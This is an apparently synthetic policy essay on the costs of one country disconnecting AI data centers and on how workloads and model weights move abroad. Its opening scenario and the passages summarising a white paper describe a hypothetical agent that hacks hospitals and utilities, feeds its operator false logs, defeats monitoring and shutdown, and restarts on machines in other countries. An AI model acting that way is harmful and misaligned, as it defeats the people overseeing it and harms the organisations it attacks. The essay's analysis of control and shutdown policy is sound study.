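# When one country disconnects AI facilities: the cost of going first and the movement of workloads abroad

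## Host states, AI facilities and the power to disconnect them

A disconnection order is a government order to take a running AI facility, or the AI work in it, out of service. A government might consider one in a case like this. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations as an agent, a system that carries out long chains of actions on its own. The agent runs on leased machines in three countries. Over several weeks, it gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring detects nothing. The developer of the original model cannot stop the adapted copy. Investigators have found the buildings where the agent runs, and one of the three governments is deciding whether to shut down the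 building in its territory.

The case adapts an illustration by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University. They ask whether US authorities could stop an agent running in one data center. Spreading the agent over three countries adds the question of what one government achieves by acting alone, which they deliberately leave aside.

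### Workloads, weights and jurisdictions

A workload is a computing job, such as training a model, answering users' requests (inference) or running agents. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Many companies rent their computing from a cloud provider, which groups its data centers into named geographic areas called cloud regions, and customers choose a region when placing a workload. The host state is the country where a facility stands, and the home state is the country where its operator has its headquarters. For a data center in Norway run by an American company, Norway is the host state and the United States is the home state.

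According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), inference benefits from being close to users, because distance delays the answer, while training depends far less on location. Serving a model also takes much less computing than training it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that the sites able to run a dangerous system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites able to produce one. A government that hosts a large training cluster therefore controls something scarcer than a government that hosts only one running copy of a finished model, which could run at many other sites.

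Governments can also limit AI computing by refusing to allow new data centers, and this has become common in the United States. Brookings describes county moratoriums already in force and bipartisan bills for statewide ones. In the November 2026 elections, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such a refusal costs the jurisdiction future investment and tax revenue, but it doesn't cut off services that hospitals and banks already use. It also displaces computing slowly, because the developer has to find another site and build on it, and in some places getting power and a grid connection alone takes years.

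An order against a running facility immediately interrupts service to existing customers and leaves expensive chips idle. The displaced work can move to existing machines, if some are free, without waiting for construction. Experience with moratoriums is therefore a poor guide to what a disconnection order would cost or how quickly the work would move.

### From the developer's own shutdown to the power grid

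Colgan and colleagues list six responses in escalating order. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the most costly and the least precise.

| Rung | Response | Who carries it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
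| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines that the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centers | Many private parties have to act, and the legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both |
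| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computing outside US jurisdiction |

The grid matters only if the earlier responses have failed, and the paper gives four ways they could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the system acts autonomously. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people responsible may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Four such failures in a row look improbable if they are independent, but Colgan and colleagues argue that they are not, because a capable system could cause each of them by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge.

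The rungs of the ladder also differ in which government can most easily use them, a distinction the ladder doesn't make because it covers only the United States. Shutting down the model (rung 3) is done through the developer, and the government of the country where the developer is headquartered has the most power over it. Shutting down the building, its network links or its power supply (rungs 4 to 6) requires people and equipment on site, which gives the host state the advantage. In the opening case, the government considering an order is probably not that of the developer's home state. If so, the more precise and less disruptive responses are largely outside its direct reach, and it has to begin with the more disruptive ones.

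Even the United States, home to most of the leading developers and host to much of their computing, is badly placed to cut power to AI facilities as a last resort. Colgan and colleagues find that if officials concluded tomorrow that an AI system had escaped its deployer's control, neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut its power fast enough. Officials might also struggle to locate the machines. Cutting the grid connection might not shut them down, since on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events in which that connection failed. Several legal and institutional uncertainties would also slow enforcement. If private firms do not act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court, and Colgan and colleagues consider the grid a weak backstop at best.

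This finding applies to a middle range of danger. In a civilizational emergency, according to the paper, governments might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. The same limit applies to the question of acting alone, since a government that expected a catastrophe within days would be unlikely to compare its losses with its neighbors'. That comparison matters when a system does serious but limited harm and the case for ordering a disconnection is good but not overwhelming.

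In a footnote, the white paper limits its discussion to agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. It adds that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device, and that pulling the plug "is unlikely to work" if a system can resume on other machines faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order. The white paper sets this case aside, but it may be the usual one for a host state surrounded by countries that do not act. The agent need not be cunning, since a paying customer can restart a workload abroad just as well.

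The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to use it. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. An order could follow an incident such as interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills ten or more people or causes at least $100 million in damage, or a loss of control. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights, so it could restart the model if the government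 allowed.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu was pressing for passage before the end of the current Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A more drastic bill from September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is also in committee. It would let a new federal department order dangerous systems off the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

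Lieu's bill would do little in the opening case. Its orders go to the company, and it makes no provision for the building or the power supplier. The mid-sized firm that runs the agent would probably fall below the revenue threshold. The original developer would probably exceed it, but an order to the developer cannot stop a copy that the developer does not control. The bill also excludes incidents in structured testing, although one of the two events its sponsors cite as their reason for the bill began in an internal test. In that event, an agent built on OpenAI models breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

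The sponsors' other example shows what a home state can do without touching any facility. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive, after which two of the developer Anthropic's models went offline. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) identifies them as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the interruption was temporary. Lieu calls the directive a "blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and says the shutdown was felt around the world. He is arguing for a new power, so he has reason to make the existing one look clumsy. When a company withdraws its own model, the model can't keep running at the company's facilities in other countries, as it could after a disconnection order. But this method works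 only if the company obeys and controls every copy of the weights, and that control is missing in the opening case.

### Where the computing stands and who runs it

The United States hosts more than half of the world's large-scale computing. The usual figure is 54 percent, a 2025 estimate by the market analysts Synergy Research Group. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a share of worldwide computing capacity, but the title of Synergy's release refers to hyperscale data centers, the very large facilities that big cloud and internet companies use for ordinary cloud work as well as AI. The American share of AI computing could therefore be higher or lower. The distribution may also shift, because in May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build data centers there for the most advanced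 AI.

Richardson and colleagues searched public sources on 193 countries to learn who operates the facilities in the rest of the world. They recorded 775 existing and planned projects in 123 of those countries, worth a total of $360 billion, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. They could not find the number of chips for most projects, so they used investment as a proxy for computing capacity. By that measure, US companies operate 48 percent of the total and 56 percent of the projects with a reported AI use. Domestic operators account for 11 percent of the total, and Chinese companies for 5 percent, mostly inside China.

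The reported foreign-operated share is about 53 percent, but this counts Chinese companies in China as foreign. The paper's own breakdown implies about 49 percent. The larger uncertainty is that 36 percent of the investment has no identified operator. Among projects with a known operator, the American share rises to about three quarters. But public information on China is thin, which may make American operators look more dominant than they are.

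An operator's nationality matters because international law recognizes more than one basis for jurisdiction. Under the territorial principle a state may regulate what happens on its soil, which gives the host state its claim. Under the nationality principle it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad, which gives the home state a claim to the same building. Richardson and colleagues combine the two for the United States. It has territorial jurisdiction over 54 percent of capacity, and its companies operate 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent:

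0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

For AI projects, substituting 56 percent for 48 gives a result of about 80 percent. These figures combine a count of hyperscale capacity with a sample of announced investments, and the authors present them as an initial estimate. The figures also describe a possible legal claim, which is much weaker than control. According to the paper, whether a claim yields control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. An order to switch off machines in another country would intrude further, and the authors expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims with the host.

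If a host state acts alone to disconnect a foreign-operated AI facility, displaced customers may not need a new supplier, because the operator often has other cloud regions. But if the operator's home state agrees with the order, it can instruct the company to refuse the work everywhere else. For much of the world's computing outside China, that home state is the United States. However, Richardson and colleagues identified more than $10 billion of projects with no known American or Chinese operator, in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. The United States and China have no known operator to instruct for those projects, so the decision may rest with the host, or with a third country whose company runs the site.

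A home state may also side with its company against the order. Brookings sees host states' powers as a risk to the United States, because local law may compel a company to change its operations and because a host could use its hold over American facilities as leverage in a dispute. The operator's home government may see a disconnection order as that kind of leverage, even if the host regards it as emergency protection.

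### The argument against acting alone

These facts supply the materials for a simple argument that a government should not disconnect AI facilities unless others do so too:

1. The state that acts bears the cost of its order.
2. The work that it stops resumes in other countries.
3. The other host states do not follow with orders of their own.

Therefore the state pays and the harm continues, and it would have done better to abstain.

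The first premise is true of almost any order, but only part of the cost is a reason not to go first. Idle chips and interrupted services would hurt the state even if every other host acted on the same day. The relevant part is the first-mover cost, which is how much more a state loses by acting alone than it would if the other host states acted too. It consists largely of business and investment that leave for countries that did nothing.

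The second premise can hold to different degrees, measured by the leakage rate, which is the share of disconnected work that resumes in other countries. In the opening case, that work includes both the agent and the lawful workloads of many customers, because they share a data center and an order that shuts the whole building stops them all. The acting state becomes poorer when the lawful work moves abroad, and the order fails in its purpose when the agent resumes there. The agent and the lawful work can move at different rates, so using a single rate for both will misstate either the cost or the benefit of the order.

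The third premise concerns the refuge states, the hosts that do not act and take in the displaced work. It is the least settled of the three because how other governments behave may depend on what the first one does. They may welcome the new business, or they may have been waiting for another government to act first. The second premise depends on the third, since work can resume abroad only where a government tolerates it. If each of the three governments in the opening case expects the other two to be refuge states, none of them issues a disconnection order, even if all three would have preferred to act together.

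## What a state loses by acting alone

Suppose that one of the three governments in the opening case shuts down the building on its territory and the other two do nothing. Domestic users lose services. The utility and the treasury lose income, and investors may put their next data centers elsewhere. The operator's home state may retaliate, and the operator may sue. For each of these losses, the first-mover cost is a difference:

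first-mover cost = loss from acting alone − loss from acting together

The difference can be negative, because some losses are larger when every host state acts. The last column of the table gives the likely direction of the change, which is inferred rather than measured.

| Loss | Who pays | For how long | If other host states act too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services to domestic users | The facility's customers and the people they serve | Until service returns, from home or abroad | Mostly grows, because fewer places can take over the work |
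| Tax, power and lease income | Treasury, local government, utility, landlord | While the site is idle, and longer if customers stay away | Unchanged during the order, smaller afterwards |
| Future investment | Workers, suppliers, local government, treasury | Years | Shrinks, because investors have fewer safer places to go |
| Retaliation by the home state | Exporters, and industries that need the home state's goods | As long as the home state chooses | Probably shrinks, because retaliating against many partners is costly |
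| Investors' compensation claims | Treasury | Years of litigation | Each state still faces its own claims; the defense is easier, but the damages may be larger |

### Services: the Italian block of ChatGPT

In 2023, Italy cut its residents off from an AI service, OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Italian data protection authority found on March 31 that ChatGPT violated data protection law. The block began on April 1 and ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. Developers in nearby countries kept their access, so economists could study the block's effects by comparing them with developers in Italy.

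Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of the code-hosting platform GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. They calculated how much the Italians' output changed after the block and subtracted the change among the Austrians and French over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all three countries alike. Their preferred measure of output was the release, a version of a program ready for others to install. Among developers who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days, about half the average of 2.4 percent. Over the next three business days the effect was no longer significant.

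Many Italians seem to have spent those first days looking for a way around the block. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Over the week, the use of hidden entry points to the anonymity network Tor rose by roughly 9 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers lost time looking for a workaround and then resumed working with ChatGPT.

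However, the halving of releases is a fragile result. Releases are rare, broader measures of output showed no significant change, and developers without an affiliation showed no effect. The same economists have since replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 developers, adds Spain to the comparison and finds no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Italian developers did resolve fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced developers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing them down.

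*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, comparing 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. It also found that access raised productivity most for less experienced developers, which contradicts the 2024 finding. A government that wants a single estimate of the loss to software developers would do better with 6 percent than with 50, but the studies disagree about which developers lost productivity.

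The stock market reacted more strongly. According to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), shares of Italian firms with high exposure to the technology underperformed those of less exposed firms by around 9 percent during the block. That is a lot for a four-week block that many people evaded, and it may partly reflect investors' fear of further restrictions. The same group's follow-up, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, is more useful for estimating what a country loses by going first. It found that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firm and still had ChatGPT. If the foreign analysts' governments had blocked it too, the Italians would have lost just as much help but fallen less far behind their competitors.

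Italy's experience is only a rough guide to the effects of a disconnection order. ChatGPT was a few months old and often wrong, and Italian developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant also built on OpenAI's technology. Companies now give AI agents whole tasks, so a similar interruption would probably do more damage. Italy also blocked access to a service while the machines behind it kept running elsewhere. A disconnection order stops machines on the state's territory but leaves residents free to use the same service running on machines abroad. They may not need a VPN, since the operator can redirect their requests to another country.

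### Relocation helps the users and weakens the order

The loss of services is unusual because it may be smaller when a state acts alone. If the displaced work resumes in a refuge state, domestic users may soon have their service back. If all three governments act, users have fewer places to turn to and may go without for longer. This comparison excludes the disadvantage against foreign competitors.

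But relocation also defeats the order if the agent it targets moves abroad with the other workloads. A minister who warns both that all the work will move abroad and that domestic hospitals will lose their AI services is counting some of the same work twice. The hospitals keep whatever services can move, and if some cannot, the order has at least stopped that part of the work.

The acting state does best if the lawful work moves without the agent, which depends on what the operator and its customers restart elsewhere. Some lawful users cannot follow. A hospital that has to keep patient data in the country cannot switch to a foreign cloud region, so its loss lasts until a domestic facility has room or the government relaxes the rule.

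Relocation also changes who bears the loss. Users recover, but the utility, the landlord and the local government keep losing income. Customers also have less reason to come back the sooner they settle elsewhere.

### Tax, power and lease income

A host state earns much less from a data center than the operator does. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips. If the chips are rented out 70 percent of the time at $10 an hour each, the data center takes in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Under the paper's baseline assumptions for the United States, electricity costs less than 5 percent of revenue. The utility therefore loses less than about $10 million a month when the data center is disconnected, while the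 operator may lose nearly $200 million.

Many governments have already waived part of a facility's taxes to attract it, so they have less tax revenue to lose by disconnecting it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value typical US state incentives at $338 million over the life of the data center they model. Jobs and local contracts are worth more to the host than to the operator, but a running data center spends most of its money on chips and servers, which account for about 80 percent of capital costs and usually come from abroad.

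While the order is in force, these losses are the same whether or not neighboring countries also act, because an idle building buys no power. Once the order ends, more customers will return if the other hosts also acted, because those customers will have had fewer places to sign new contracts. Even if they don't return, the site may keep its value because grid connections are scarce. A utility with an unused 100-megawatt connection could probably find another buyer, although a long legal dispute over the building might prevent this.

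### Future investment

The investment loss can be much larger. Nobody has measured how investors respond to a disconnection order, so the usual approach is to borrow an estimate of what lost time costs them. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay before opening reduces the value of a 100-megawatt US data center by $543 million, or about 5.5 percent of a total of roughly $10 billion. Multiplying by ten gives a rough figure for one gigawatt:

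| Delay | Loss at 100 megawatts | Loss at 1 gigawatt, scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $1.8 billion |
| 6 months | $353 million | $3.5 billion |
| 12 months | $543 million | $5.4 billion |
| 18 months | $877 million | $8.8 billion |

The scaling treats a large site as ten small ones, although larger sites have more trouble getting power. The cost of delay also rises unevenly, by $353 million in the first six months and only $190 million in the next six. Phillips-Robins and colleagues place more weight on the trends than on any one figure. They recommend that democracies build faster, and a large cost of delay supports that recommendation.

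A delay is an imperfect stand-in for a disconnection. The model discounts future money at about 6 percent a year after inflation, so moving a $10 billion project back by one year costs about

$10 billion − ($10 billion ÷ 1.06) ≈ $0.57 billion

This is close to the model's result, which suggests that the figure mainly reflects the cost of waiting. A delay postpones most of the spending along with the revenue, because the chips usually arrive at the end of construction. In a disconnection, the operator has already paid for the chips, and they lose rental value every month as newer ones come out. Three months without revenue would cost the modeled facility almost $600 million, more than three times the loss from a three-month delay, unless the operator could serve its customers from other sites. The delay estimate therefore probably understates the operator's direct loss from a disconnection.

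The $543 million figure probably overstates what the host state loses, because that loss falls on the investor, who may be foreign. The state loses the jobs, contracts and taxes that later projects would have brought, but only if the order deters the investor from building them. It also loses some influence over AI, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can more easily inspect and regulate a company with capital sunk in its territory. If enough facilities moved abroad, the state would have few left to disconnect.

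Whether investors leave depends on how the country compares with others. In the Carnegie ranking of ten countries by the value of the same data center, the United States comes second, after the United Arab Emirates. A one-year delay in the United States alone would drop it to fifth. A similar delay in all ten would leave the order much as it was, giving investors little reason to switch countries. Future investment is therefore the clearest example of what a state loses by acting alone, because most of the loss occurs only if other countries don't face the same delay.

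Investors would also estimate the chance of another order. If they expected a 10 percent chance of one three-month disconnection during a facility's life, the figures above imply an expected loss of about $60 million, or 0.6 percent of the facility's value. The Emirates' advantage over the United States is 3.5 percent, so a risk of this size would rarely change where investors build. A 10 percent chance of permanent closure soon after opening could change that choice, because the expected loss could be about 10 percent of the facility's value, less whatever the owner recovered by moving the chips. A government can therefore limit the investment it loses by making clear what would trigger an order and how the facility could reopen.

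The Gulf is a rough comparison, since investors there also have to allow for the risk of losing a running site. For a short war with Iran, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs and an annual insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the capital invested. Together, these assumptions turn the Emirates' lead over the United States into a deficit of 1.7 percent. They call these estimates highly uncertain, and most of the effect may come from the delay rather than the fear of losing the site.

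A host state can still face this risk if it keeps its own facilities running. After Washington ordered two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, Hogg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* that the off switch was an investment risk for Canadian provinces.

### Retaliation: Canada's tax and the Nexperia chips

Since the operator bears most of the direct loss, its home government may apply pressure on its behalf. Canada's digital services tax shows how quickly such pressure can work. The tax would have taken 3 percent of the revenue that the largest technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, earned from Canadian users. According to Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025), Canada had always preferred a multilateral agreement and enacted its own tax while still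 working on such an agreement with its partners.

The first payments of Canada's digital services tax were due on Monday, June 30, 2025. On the Friday before, President Trump called off trade talks with Canada, as Reuters' *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance stalled trade talks with U.S* (2025) reported. Late on Sunday, the Canadian government announced that it would not collect the tax and would repeal it, and the two countries agreed to resume talks, aiming for a deal by July 21. Western Standard's *Petition calls on Carney government to restore $3.7 billion Google tax* gives the value of the abandoned tax in its title, presumably in Canadian dollars.

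Canada received little that lasted for dropping its digital services tax. A limited deal on some tariffs seemed close in October 2025, but the United States froze the talks again after the province of Ontario paid for an advertisement that angered Trump. In July 2026, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that Canada gets no credit for "doing something bad and then undoing it" (CityNews, *Canada's concessions have meant little to Trump administration*, 2026). Within days Trump ordered a new tariff on a range of Canadian goods (AFP, *Trump orders new 50% tariff on many Canadian goods*, 2026). The talks failed in August, and Prime Minister Mark Carney promised to match the US tariffs "dollar for dollar" (AFP, *US, Canada fail to reach trade pact to avert Trump tariffs*, 2026), but he told Parliament in September that he would not bring the tax back (Karadeglija, *Carney says he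 won't backtrack on digital services tax, streamers' CanCon payments*, 2026).

A government considering a disconnection order can draw two opposite lessons from this. The threat was credible enough to reverse a tax in three days. But giving in improved relations for only a few months, so a state that holds off to please the home state may end up with both the tariffs and a rogue agent that is still running. The comparison is limited because the tax was a permanent charge on American companies with no benefit to the United States, whereas an order against a rogue agent might protect Americans too, and their government could welcome it.

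Acting with other countries might not have protected Canada from retaliation. In a 2025 fact sheet quoted by Western Standard, the White House complained about the digital services taxes of both Canada and France. The companies' home state can threaten several countries at once, although each additional tariff also raises costs for its own importers and invites another response. A state therefore probably loses more to retaliation by going first, but the Canadian case doesn't show how much more.

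In late September 2025, the Dutch economy ministry invoked a 1952 emergency law to limit the Chinese company Wingtech's influence over its Dutch chipmaking subsidiary, Nexperia. The ministry feared that Wingtech would move technology and production to China. Shortly afterwards, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive and removed Wingtech from control. According to IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026), China then responded to the Dutch government by temporarily banning exports from a Nexperia factory in China, which threatened carmakers with a chip shortage.

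The export ban was temporary, but by May 2026 Nexperia's European and Chinese operations were still working largely independently of each other. In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech and others in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). It accuses them of building a separate supply chain in China that competes directly with Nexperia. Wingtech rejects the allegations, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state-linked newspaper. If Nexperia is right, the Dutch order was followed by the kind of production shift it was meant to prevent.

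The threatened shortage also put carmakers at risk that had nothing to do with the order, some of them outside the Netherlands. Retaliation can therefore harm countries that took no action themselves, and they may press the acting state to give way. China could apply this pressure because part of the production was in China. An AI facility similarly depends on imported chips and on the developer's updates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a model running in a local data center falls behind without those updates. An American administration that objected to an order could restrict either the chips or the updates.

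### Compensation claims by investors

In May 2026, Wingtech was also preparing international arbitration against the Netherlands over more than $8 billion in alleged damage, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*. Many states have signed investment treaties that let a foreign investor bring such a case without the help of its own government.

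These treaties generally require compensation for expropriation. Expropriation is direct when the state takes ownership, and indirect when the investor keeps the title but loses substantially all of the investment's value or the control over it. A disconnected operator still owns the building and the chips, so it would have to argue that the order was an indirect expropriation. Arbitrators typically look at how severe the loss is, how long it lasts and what the investor could reasonably have expected from the state.

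The state's main defense is public safety. Under the police powers doctrine, a state usually owes no compensation for a measure it takes in good faith to protect the public, provided the measure doesn't discriminate and is proportionate to the danger. Many newer treaties state this rule explicitly, while older ones leave more to the arbitrators.

This defense would fit well if the state issued a short order against a facility where investigators had located a dangerous agent. It would fit less well if the government stopped a foreign operator but let a domestic one keep running the same agent, or if it shut down a whole building when the operator had offered to remove the agent. The defense also becomes harder to make the longer the order lasts. If a nominally temporary order lasts for two years, the chips will have lost much of their value by the time the operator can switch them on again.

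Wingtech's case suggests that a large claim may not lead to a large payment. According to Techzine, the lawyer Onno Hennis thinks Wingtech is unlikely to receive the full amount. He says that the bar for expropriation claims is high and that Wingtech would have to separate the damage caused by the government from the damage caused by the court, which intervened almost immediately afterwards. The operator of a disconnected AI facility could prove causation more easily if the government acted alone and its order stopped the machines. A government can also spend years defending itself against even a weak claim.

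Wingtech is also suing in its own country, seeking at least 8 billion yuan in a Dongguan court under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to Techzine's *Wingtech sues Nexperia for €1 billion*. Techzine says Wingtech seeks the money from the Netherlands, while Zhang (2026), in *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, names Nexperia and other defendants, which Wingtech accuses of carrying out the Dutch measures or helping to enforce them. If Zhang is right, a company that obeys a host state's order can be sued in the owner's home state. A utility or network carrier with assets there might hesitate before helping to disconnect an AI facility.

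In these claims, the operator will find it harder to call any one order arbitrary if three governments have independently reached the same judgment about an agent. But it will also lose more, because it can no longer keep its customers by moving them to the other two countries. Each government remains liable for its own order unless the governments have agreed to share the cost.

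## How AI workloads and model weights move to another country

An operator that receives a disconnection order will usually try to keep its customers by serving them from another country. Cloud companies also plan such moves for other reasons. Cloud Computing News describes an Amazon program, Region Flex, whose internal documents proposed moving some workloads from Dublin, where power limits threaten expansion, to Frankfurt and Zaragoza. Amazon confirmed that the program exists but said some details were wrong or out of date. A planned move can take months or years, but an operator facing an order may have only hours, so it depends on what it already has abroad.

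### What the operator has to move

To resume a service abroad, the operator needs a copy of the weights, available chips to run them on, the customers' data and a way to send customers' requests to the new site.

Copying the weights is quick. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link of 10 gigabits a second carries 10 billion bits each second, so the copy takes

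8,000 billion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. At a tenth of that speed it would still take little more than two hours. Often the operator has nothing to copy, because a company that serves a model from several cloud regions already keeps the weights in each of them. In the opening case, the agent runs in three countries, so closing one building leaves working copies in the other two.

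The number of chips needed depends on the job. One server with eight chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, can hold the trillion-parameter model. That may be enough for a single agent. A popular service has to answer many people at once and may need thousands of such servers.

Customers' data can take longer to move because the operator doesn't control all of it. Cloud providers leave customers to arrange their own backups in other regions, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. A company with a recent backup abroad can restore its databases there, but one without has to copy everything out of the affected region while the machines still have power and a connection. If a disconnection order took effect immediately, these companies couldn't move their data, but a few days' notice would give most of them enough time.

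Redirecting the requests takes minutes or hours. Applications usually find a service by name, so the operator can redirect them by changing the address behind that name. Customers whose software specifies a particular region have to update that setting themselves.

An operator can complete all of these steps and still have no chips for the work. In the summer of 2025, when no government had disconnected any facilities, Amazon's AI service Bedrock ran so short of capacity that Epic Games and Thomson Reuters moved to Google Cloud, according to internal documents obtained by Business Insider and summarized in ARPU's *Why Are Epic Games and Other Customers Leaving Amazon for Google?* Inference capacity was still scarce a year later, according to the head of an Amazon partner company quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

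### How much of the work fits elsewhere

A simple model, which doesn't come from any published study, shows how spare capacity limits the leakage rate. Let *s* be the host state's share of an operator's total capacity. Let *u* be the utilization, meaning the share of capacity in use, and assume that it is the same at every site. If total capacity is 1, the disconnected sites were doing an amount of work equal to *us*, and the sites in other countries have (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*) of capacity idle. The share of the displaced work that those sites can absorb is therefore

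(1 − *u*)(1 − *s*) ÷ (*us*)

or all of it, if the result is greater than 1. All the work fits elsewhere when (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*) is at least as large as *us*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ 1 − *u*. The table gives the share that can resume abroad at once.

| Host's share of capacity | At 70% utilization | At 80% utilization | At 90% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 44% |
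| 30% | 100% | 58% | 26% |
| 50% | 43% | 25% | 11% |

At 80 percent utilization, a country with a tenth of total AI computing capacity can lose all its workloads to other countries immediately, while a country with half of the capacity can lose only a quarter of its workloads that way.

A host state is pivotal if its share of capacity is so large that the others cannot immediately absorb its work. In the model, this means a share greater than 1 − *u*, where *u* is the utilization rate. The threshold falls as chips become scarcer, so even a fairly small host can be pivotal during a shortage. At 80 percent utilization a host needs more than 20 percent of capacity, but at 95 percent it needs just over 5 percent.

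Suppose the operator in the opening case has a third of its capacity in each of the three countries and runs at 80 percent utilization. If one government acts alone, half of the displaced work fits in the other two countries. If two governments act, only an eighth of the displaced work fits in the third.

The formula gives a ceiling for a single operator. The real figure may be lower, because some idle chips will be the wrong type and customers may have reserved others for their own busy hours. But customers can switch operators, as Epic Games did, so a host that is pivotal for one company may not be pivotal for the market. Only a very large host would be pivotal for the market. If the United States has 54 percent of the world's capacity, it is pivotal at any utilization above 46 percent.

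The operator can also make room for the displaced service by stopping less valuable work in other countries, such as its own experiments. The service then resumes, but someone else bears the loss, possibly in a country that issued no order.

A pivotal host can interrupt a large training run or a mass service for a long time, but it has much less power over small jobs. If a host with half the capacity disconnects everything, there is room abroad for a quarter of the work, and that will probably include an agent that needs only one server, if someone is willing to pay for it. A host trying to stop a single agent may therefore keep a lot of lawful work out of service and still fail.

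The limit also weakens as other countries build. Before they can take all the work of a host with share *s*, their own capacity has to grow by

*u* ÷ (1 − *s*) − 1

At 80 percent utilization, the remaining sites must expand their capacity by 60 percent if the host had half of the total, and by 14 percent if it had 30 percent. Both figures assume that every site then runs at full capacity and that demand stays the same, so the real requirement is higher. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives one to two years as the typical time to bring a very large data center into operation, and four to eight years for new transmission lines. A pivotal host may therefore be able to stop part of the work from running for a year or more. That period will be shorter if the order lets the operator remove the chips, because the operator could install them in a building abroad that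 already has power.

### Services, agents and training runs

Distance matters most for services that people use directly. Qu and colleagues set a limit on the delay it causes in their model, which plans where to put the data centers that the world will need by 2030. It places them where power, water, land and fiber connections are favorable and sends the computing there by cable. A request and its answer may take 100 milliseconds in total, of which processing takes 5. The round trip through fiber adds 0.01 milliseconds for each kilometer of distance, and the model adds 20 percent because cables don't run in straight lines. The data center can therefore be as far away as

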